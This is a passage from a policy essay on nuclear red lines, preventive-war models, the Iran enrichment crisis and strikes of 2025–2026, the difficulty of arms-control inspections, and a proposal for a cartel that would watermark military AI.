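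In equilibrium, the target builds one time in three, and the enforcer attacks 60 per cent of the targets it has no evidence against. Of 300 targets, 100 build. The enforcer detects and attacks 50 of these, and also attacks 30 of the 50 it missed. It attacks 120 of the 200 targets that have built nothing, so 120 of its 200 attacks are mistakes. If it could detect more than 56 per cent of programmes, targets would no longer gain from building, so none would build and the enforcer would not attack.

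Debs and Monteiro also found that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In the example, if a war costs the enforcer only 10 and still costs the target 20, the target builds less often, about 18 per cent of the time. But the share of all targets that the enforcer attacks by mistake rises from 40 to 49 per cent.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) extended the problem over time. In its model, the enforcer has imperfect information about a programme's progress and, if the two sides reach no deal, attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme makes progress and when the enforcer finds out. The outcome can therefore be a bomb that takes the enforcer by surprise, a crisis over suspected progress, or a war based on a mistake.

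Waiting makes sense because the war may become unnecessary. Using the original costs, let *h* be the chance that the target finishes a bomb in the next month, and *m* the chance that a deal, a technical failure or better evidence removes the need for war. Striking now costs the enforcer 20. Waiting a month and then striking if necessary has an expected cost of

100h + 20(1 − h − m).

Waiting is better when *m* > 4*h*. If the target might instead move out of reach of the enforcer's bombs and finish its weapon later, the enforcer has to add that chance to *h*. Two enforcers with the same intelligence can therefore disagree about how long to wait if one has heavier bombs.

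Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that, in Bas and Coe's model, sabotage and improved intelligence can encourage some states to seek nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that slowing a programme or learning more about it lets an enforcer delay its attack, which makes the programme's early stages safer for the target.

### Programmes that governments attacked or left alone

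The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled data on cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that both were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if their foreign policy interests differed sharply, or if the target state's government was highly autocratic. They concluded that governments will accept serious consequences to attack a programme they find threatening enough. Bas and Coe put more weight on how far the programme had advanced and what intelligence agencies believed about it.

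The editorial introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes, many of them on officially peaceful programmes under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting. Iran, for example, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Israel destroyed it the following year. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times during the 1980s. Because the cases are few and mostly in the Middle East, they are a better guide to which relationships are dangerous than to how much evidence attackers require.

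North Korea shows that a state can cross declared red lines without being attacked. President Clinton said in 1993 that it could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb, and President Bush said in 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons there. North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, which left no doubt that it had crossed the line. Clinton's officials had considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed many people around Seoul. Iran tried to deter an attack with missiles and allied armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, but they did not prevent one.

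### Israel's line and the American line

In September 2012, Netanyahu set Iran a limit of one bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium, which analysts took to mean roughly 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent. He expected Iran to reach the limit by the following spring or summer. But Iran converted much of its 20 per cent uranium into oxide for reactor fuel, which it could not feed straight back into centrifuges. Its stock of the gas was still just under 200 kg in November 2013, when it agreed to interim limits.

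President Obama declined to adopt this line. He said his policy was to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, which would let Iran go much further than Netanyahu's limit would. Delay was also riskier for Israel than for the United States. Israeli officials worried that Iran would enter a "zone of immunity" once it had enough centrifuges at Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain near Qom. The United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten Fordow, and Israel did not.

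### Breakout time in practice

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked with breakout time, which depends on how much uranium a state has, how far it has enriched it and how many centrifuges it can run. Centrifuges raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

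work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are their proportions of uranium-235. The rows of the table apply the formula to one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with waste at 0.3, 0.7, 5 and 20 per cent.

| Starting material | Work still needed | Share of the work from natural uranium |
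|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 193 units | 100% |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 52 units | 27% |
| Enriched to 20% | 9 units | 5% |
| Enriched to 60% | 2 units | 1% |

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent, because centrifuges have to process so much material to remove the uranium-238. A state that stores uranium at 60 per cent has therefore already done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

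Before the interim agreement of 2013, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 deal was meant to lengthen it to at least a year. It limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the stock to 300 kg of uranium gas, and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060 of the oldest type. The IAEA's 25 kg benchmark for one bomb counts only the uranium-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If each centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units a year, making that much from natural uranium would take about 14 months. Using the permitted stock as well would cut this to just under a year.

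That year gave other governments time to detect a breakout and respond, as Nitze's test required, but it lasted only while Iran observed the limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in stages a year later. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, after sabotage at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel.

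By spring 2022 Iran had about 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb. This was well beyond what Netanyahu had said Israel would tolerate, but Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants for another three years. By 13 June 2025 the IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is the basis for the common claim that Iran had enough for ten bombs.

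By then, Iran's breakout time was very short. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from an American advocacy group that favours close ties with Israel, estimated that Iran could have enriched all its most advanced material to 90 per cent in less than a month. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. Inspectors were visiting Iranian plants almost daily, so they might have noticed a breakout sooner, but other governments would have had only days to act.

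Once breakout time had fallen to a week, it could hardly fall further. The important questions were then whether Iran had a working warhead design and whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb.

### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can weigh, sample and seal cylinders of uranium gas, and compare a plant's reports with its operating records. The IAEA had therefore measured 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, or about 98 per cent, and estimated the rest, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Centrifuges were already harder to count. Inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them, so Iran could have built machines that no outsider had recorded.

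Work on a warhead leaves much less to measure. Engineers can model an implosion on a computer and test the conventional explosives, without uranium, at military sites the IAEA does not routinely visit. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Scientists who took part could keep their knowledge after it stopped. The decision to build a bomb would leave still less evidence, since Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could make it in a private conversation.

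In the months before the first attack, American intelligence agencies, the Israeli government and the IAEA largely agreed about Iran's uranium, but they disagreed about its work on a warhead and whether it had decided to build a weapon.

| | US intelligence | Israeli government | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Stock at its highest level | Enough for nine bombs | Enough for about ten bombs, if enriched further |
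| Warhead | Iran was not building a weapon, though it was better placed to do so | Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its uranium into weapons | No proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon; unanswered questions about undeclared material |
| Decision | Khamenei had not authorised a weapon | Iran could have a bomb within months, or within a year | No finding |

Israel published little evidence for its claim about new steps. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes quiet weaponisation work that gives the claim some support. But design work that shortens the time to a bomb is compatible with the American view that Khamenei had not ordered one. In June 2025 President Trump told reporters that he did not care what his intelligence director had said, and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon.

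The published timelines also measured different things. Iran might have needed a week to enrich enough uranium and several months to build a crude device. According to news reports of American intelligence, a weapon that Iran could deliver to a target would have taken up to three years. A politician could therefore cite the shortest figure and a sceptic the longest, and both would be quoting the intelligence accurately.

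### The attacks of June 2025

By spring 2025 the United States had moved its own red line. In May its negotiator, Steve Witkoff, said that enrichment was a red line and that Iran could not keep even 1 per cent of its enrichment capability. This line was much easier to verify than one set at building a weapon, but Iran had already crossed it, having enriched uranium openly for almost twenty years.

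On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, and said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit but cancelled after Israel attacked on 13 June. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June.

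Israel bombed nuclear facilities and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended on 24 June. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges at the three sites. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

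The attacks did less to the uranium itself. AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026) describes a satellite image from 9 June 2025 of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. Analysts believe the containers held highly enriched uranium. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) lists two important sites that nobody attacked that June: an underground complex near Natanz known as Pickaxe Mountain, and the Taleghan 2 building at the Parchin military site.

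The attackers had to estimate the effects of their strikes without access to the sites. Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, while the Pentagon later suggested up to two years. Inspectors could have narrowed the range of estimates, but the IAEA had withdrawn them all for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

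### From the first war to the second

On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were already restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended. They said Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, fully resumed cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its uranium. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November.

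By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to 12 of the 13 undamaged nuclear facilities. The other was in early construction and held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into the bombed plants or reported on the uranium there. "This cannot go on forever," the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in January, according to JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely*. By then the agency had gone seven months without checking a uranium stock that its guidelines require it to verify monthly.

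The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported to member states on 27 February that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, clearing damage or protecting the entrance against another attack. Seeing more vehicles would not have shown which, but a visit by inspectors could have. *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, said that the agency and Western governments believed most of the highly enriched uranium was intact.

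The United States massed forces in the region while it negotiated with Iran. American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were to follow in the first week of March. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that the first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated against targets across the region, including data centres in the Gulf.

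Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. A strike also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The attacks on Isfahan, where most of the uranium probably was, were less intense than in 2025. The heaviest fighting wound down in April without a settlement.

Trump called preventing an Iranian bomb a major reason for the war, but also insisted that the previous year's strikes had obliterated the programme. Both statements could be true if Iran had begun to rebuild or still had a significant amount of uranium. But the evidence was weaker than in June 2025, when inspectors had measured a large stock of uranium and governments disagreed about what Iran was doing with it. In February 2026 nobody could confirm where the uranium was. The war also had other aims, so it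 is hard to know how much the nuclear evidence influenced American and Israeli leaders.

### The state of the uranium and of inspections

In April 2026 Grossi told AP that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan. The IAEA thought about 200 kg was in the tunnels there, but could not check whether its seals were intact. He called this "our best estimate". By June, after three months of war, the agency's overall assessment had barely changed, according to a Reuters report carried by Shafaq News. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a "near-total" loss of monitoring. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the war began.

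Even the location of the fourth enrichment plant is uncertain. Grossi said in April that it was at Isfahan and had apparently escaped both sets of attacks, although Iran had told the IAEA in February that the plant had been "subjected to" military attack. The agency wrote in June that it did not know precisely where the plant was, and it has never been able to establish whether the plant contains centrifuges or uranium.

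On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), council action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any resolution. Iranian officials offered to accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, but talks that month produced no breakthrough.

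The IAEA reported on 13 November that its inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that five days later Grossi said the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. The 440.9 kg is therefore an estimate for 13 June 2025, and nobody has published a verified figure since.

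Grossi also said in October that there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities. Satellites can support such a statement about known sites, but they are much less useful for finding a small plant inside an ordinary building or a tunnel.

Iran could enrich its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade in a small plant. Suppose it has hidden a single group of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing five units of enrichment work a year. They could produce one bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium in about four weeks from 60 per cent uranium, compared with more than six years from natural uranium. The breakout time depends on whether Iran can recover its 60 per cent uranium and whether it has working centrifuges somewhere, and inspectors currently cannot determine either. If it has no such centrifuges, the material will stay at 60 per cent until it builds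 some. Some specialists think a crude bomb could use 60 per cent uranium directly, though it would need more material and be heavier.

Iran shows no sign of giving up the uranium. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called surrendering it a "red line" on 21 November. Eight days later, the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the IAEA could not demand access to attacked facilities while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The United States has offered a reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests its own knowledge has large gaps.

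### Competing readings

Netanyahu's line probably restrained Iran for a while. Iran kept its stock of uranium gas below the stated amount for more than a year, but it was also under severe economic sanctions and had a use for the converted uranium as fuel. The 2015 limits restrained Iran more clearly. Inspectors confirmed that Iran complied, and it kept complying for about a year after the United States withdrew. But those limits came with sanctions relief, so Iran's compliance is weak evidence of what a threat alone would have achieved.

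In separate work, Bas and Coe argue that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the target more, but it is also backed by the threat of war rather than just sanctions. The 2015 agreement fits this pattern reasonably well. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and many of its installed centrifuges, and in return kept the right to enrich and gained access to frozen money.

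The American red line, a finished weapon, is harder to judge. There is no public evidence that Iran ever crossed it. American threats may have worked, or Khamenei may have wanted only the option of a bomb and would have stopped there anyway. American intelligence agencies believed he had suspended the weapons programme in 2003, long before Obama stated his policy.

Supporters of the attacks see them as overdue enforcement. Iran had accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which no other state without nuclear weapons has done, and had failed for years to answer inspectors' questions. After the attacks it no longer had a known working enrichment plant, and it had not visibly begun to rebuild. The Jewish Press's editorial argues that the stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it prompted the strikes. That refusal may help explain the war of 2026, but not the attack of June 2025, because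 inspectors had measured nearly all of the 60 per cent uranium before Israel struck.

Critics reply that the attacks replaced the red lines rather than enforcing them. If the American line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, neither US intelligence nor the IAEA had found that Iran had crossed it. If the line was any enrichment at all, Iran had crossed it openly years earlier, and the United States announced it only weeks before the first attack, so Iran could hardly have stayed within it. Both attacks also came between rounds of negotiation, which makes it harder for Iran, or any later target, to believe that holding back will keep it safe.

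The models explain the timing differently. Bas and Coe would expect an attack when a bomb seemed imminent, as Israel said it did. Debs and Monteiro's work points to the losses an attacker expects from war. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and destroyed much of Iran's air defences that October. An attack had become less dangerous for Israel and more likely to succeed, so the same uncertain evidence could more easily justify one. Both conditions changed within about a year, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

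The wars made the threshold much harder to verify, but verification had already weakened before them. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the agreement that allowed wider inspections, and outsiders had not been able to count its centrifuges since. In June 2025, inspectors also lost track of the uranium stock, which they had measured and known better than any other part of the programme. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that inspections will never return to their level before the attacks, according to Jawa Pos' *Iran*.

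The two sides blame each other for this. Western governments point out that Iran is legally required to admit inspectors and that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle prevents them from visiting the damaged plants. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, published by the Iranian news agency ABNA24, argues that Iran's enemies could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets.

American analysts had been assessing Khamenei's intentions, and their finding that he had not authorised a weapon is little help in predicting what his successors will decide now that he has been killed. Two attacks may also have strengthened the case in Tehran for having a bomb. An enforcer considering a third attack would learn little by waiting while inspectors remain shut out, and would have fewer known targets to hit.

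## Why states refuse the inspections that would settle the question

Iran has complained that its enemies could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The complaint may be self-serving, but the risk is real. Inspectors who search a military base for a forbidden weapon also see how strong the roof is, where the guards stand and what other weapons are there. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even when it has stayed within the red line and the inspection would prove it.

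Coe and Vaynman (2019) developed this point into a theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could save money by agreeing on limits. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. But a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by allowing inspections, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states seldom allow them.

### Enough access to reassure, too much to be safe

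In one model, a target can arm in secret and an enforcer can monitor it. In each period, the enforcer either takes a costly step, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle their disputes. The target decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out. Before then, the enforcer may detect it, and inspections make detection more likely. Under a deal, the target does not arm and the enforcer rewards it with a more generous settlement.

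A deal has to meet two requirements. Coe and Vaynman call one of them transparency: the enforcer must be likely enough to catch cheating that the target prefers to comply. Leaving out the discount for delay, this means

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k.

Here λ is the chance that an investment succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the enforcer detects an investment that has not succeeded, and S is the largest reward the enforcer can offer for compliance. T is how much better off the target would be with the new weapons than if the enforcer caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the investment. The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

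Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, T is 70 and k is 0.6. The temptation is then 6.4, and the target complies only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent.

The other requirement, security, is that the enforcer must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose the enforcer can detect 20 per cent of cheating with its own satellites and spies, and that attacking would then leave it 6 units worse off than keeping the deal. Suppose also that for every ten percentage points of detection inspectors add, they reveal enough about the target's defences to make attacking 2 units more attractive. Above 50 per cent detection, the enforcer would do better to attack. But detection has to reach 60 per cent to deter cheating, so no level of access is acceptable to both sides. If each ten points made attacking only 1 unit more attractive, any detection level from 60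 to 80 per cent would work.

In general, a deal is impossible when deterring cheating requires more access than the target can safely allow. If the enforcer's own intelligence is good enough, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

The obstacle to a deal also disappears if inspectors learn only whether the target is arming. In the model, a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the enforcer would know at once that the target had started to arm and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. Debs and Monteiro had traced preventive wars to uncertainty about secret arming. Coe and Vaynman add that this uncertainty persists because the enforcer cannot promise not to exploit what inspectors see.

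Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the enforcer never gets a false alarm, and they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. The model is therefore probably too optimistic for capabilities that outsiders can only estimate.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the deal forbids. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants. Building warheads leaves far less to see, so checking a ban on it might mean searching many military bases. This helps explain why the 2015 deal with Iran provided for inspectors to monitor enrichment plants closely, but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The trade-off is also less severe in countries where newspapers already report on military affairs and private firms own the relevant sites, because inspections there reveal less.

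### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in full view, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore had no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required factory inspections.

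Britain resisted inspections partly because they would expose its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers also worried that if French inspectors saw how little Britain had, France might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

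The superpowers faced the same difficulty from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. While negotiating the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty had much narrower inspections. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

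That change of mind fits the theory, but it came under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted an agreement for other reasons, which may have made inspections look less dangerous. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book by Vaynman that gives politics a larger role, arguing that the uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

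Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including Iraq's, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share measures how large the arms races were, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

### Espionage through the UN inspections in Iraq

By the late 1990s Iraq had few forbidden weapons left, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life and his government. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at his palaces and at sites belonging to a security agency that guarded him and had also hidden the weapons programmes. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and information about his guards would have helped them.

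Saddam's suspicions had a basis. The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which relied on governments to lend it experts and intelligence. From 1996, operatives monitored Iraqi military radio during inspections to find out where Iraq was moving or hiding weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Scott Ritter, an American who ran UNSCOM's intelligence gathering, said the operatives sent the encrypted signals to Bahrain by satellite for the CIA to decode.

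The US government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio traffic, and said UNSCOM had requested it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports in January 1999 said that information obtained this way had helped the United States choose targets for its bombing of Iraq the previous month. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because it had the same institutions guard both its weapons and its leaders.

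In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that, in another operation, American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with finding forbidden weapons and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly on the report.

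It is less certain whether inspectors were involved in a coup attempt in Iraq in June 1996. Ritter wrote that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in the country at the time and might have organised it, but CBS News cautioned that he did not prove all his claims.

Fear of espionage explains well which sites Iraq closed. Coe and Vaynman also reject the idea that Saddam was trying to keep Iran guessing, although he told the FBI that Iran worried him. He could have had both motives. They conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if these had not exposed it to espionage, and that the war would then have been avoided. That is harder to accept, because Iraq did open its sites in late 2002 and the United States invaded anyway.

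### Neutral inspectors, managed access and yes-or-no answers

Sending a neutral inspector who reports only whether the target is complying can ease the trade-off. After the espionage reports, a UN panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 hired its own staff. But a target may still fear that a foreign intelligence service will recruit the inspectors, and the enforcer may doubt that a neutral body will report what it finds.

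**Managed access** lets inspectors into a sensitive site but limits what they can see or do there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It can also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. Governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, so these rules have not been tested in a real dispute.

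The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, used a simpler form of managed access. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid their exact shape. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. This was much easier than looking for a secret programme, because both countries had declared their bases and agreed what inspectors would count.

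Managed access worked less well at Parchin, an Iranian military site. In September 2015, Iranian technicians took samples there for the IAEA under the agency's monitoring. That December, the IAEA reported that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. A host that can delay access for years may be able to hide evidence of a violation as well as legitimate secrets.

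**Yes-or-no instruments** measure something secret but display only whether it passes an agreed test. The INF Treaty used this idea at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, which made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one. American inspectors outside the factory could X-ray departing canisters with a machine designed to show whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The arrangement lasted until inspections ended in 2001, although the Soviets sent out several missiles unscanned in 1990 because of a dispute over how to operate the machine.

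For warheads, engineers put a radiation detector and a computer behind an "information barrier", which lets out only a red or green light. In August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors such a system at Los Alamos. It tested whether a real weapon component in a closed container had agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. No treaty has yet used such a system to confirm that an object is a warhead.

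One obstacle is that both sides have to trust the device. The inspector has to believe that the host has not rigged its result, and the host has to believe that it is not recording secrets. In 2016, physicists at Princeton and Yale tested a way round this, using metal cubes instead of warheads. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead then fills in the gaps and leaves a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about its design.

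Even a perfect device can examine only what the host presents. It can confirm that a declared object is a warhead or that a departing missile is permitted, but it cannot show that the host has no undeclared second factory. These instruments are therefore better at checking whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete.

### Technologies that defeat agreements

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range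 of uses and how cheaply users can adopt it.

Inspections must be more intrusive when prohibited uses of a technology are hard to distinguish from permitted ones. If the technology is also integrated into many other activities, intrusive inspections are more dangerous for the inspected state, because access to the same equipment or site is likely to reveal something about those activities.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
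|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Many states accept inspections of their nuclear technology, even though it is dual-use. A visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but not that they would expose West Germany's other defences.

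Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and which are widely integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. The superpowers faced this problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. By then satellites also supported ordinary military operations and commercial shipping. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could create an "unacceptable risk" of disclosing information.

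To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe divided the history of 24 military technologies into 29 cases, five of them in the dead zone. Only one of the five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The pattern is clear, but it rests on only five cases and on ratings they made themselves. They also consider only the effect of technology when other conditions are equal, and relations between the superpowers were worsening during much of the anti-satellite talks.

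Vaynman and Volpe also explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently from Coe and Vaynman. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe point out that satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not distinguish military rockets from space rockets, since both used the same boosters and pads. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped, but only the move to silos was a choice about how to deploy a weapon, and Vaynman and Volpe later based a proposal for AI on it.

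### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe made that proposal in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same software can plan deliveries for a company or an army, so inspectors could not easily tell civilian from military use from outside. To check how a state was using a system, they might need to see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which would expose military and commercial secrets far beyond the scope of the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA that would inspect the most capable general models. Technical proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to avoid such disclosure.

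They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to distinguish. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look more like a cargo vessel. But governments could require military AI to look different from civilian AI, just as they once made missiles easier to recognise by moving them into silos.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a cartel of leading states and companies should set these requirements. Its members could put verifiable digital watermarks in military systems, run the systems on special chips or isolated networks, and require auditable explanations of their decisions. They would check one another's compliance and supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules for selling nuclear technology.

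Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at higher prices. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are major customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

The main weakness of watermarking military systems is that the same general AI system can do both civilian and military work. Vaynman and Volpe include this ability in their definition of advanced AI. They also mention that in 2024 Anthropic put its commercial Claude model into a top-secret environment to help an American nuclear agency evaluate risks. A watermark can identify a military system, but a system without one isn't necessarily civilian, because a government could cheat by using an unmarked commercial model to plan operations or write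 code for cyberattacks.

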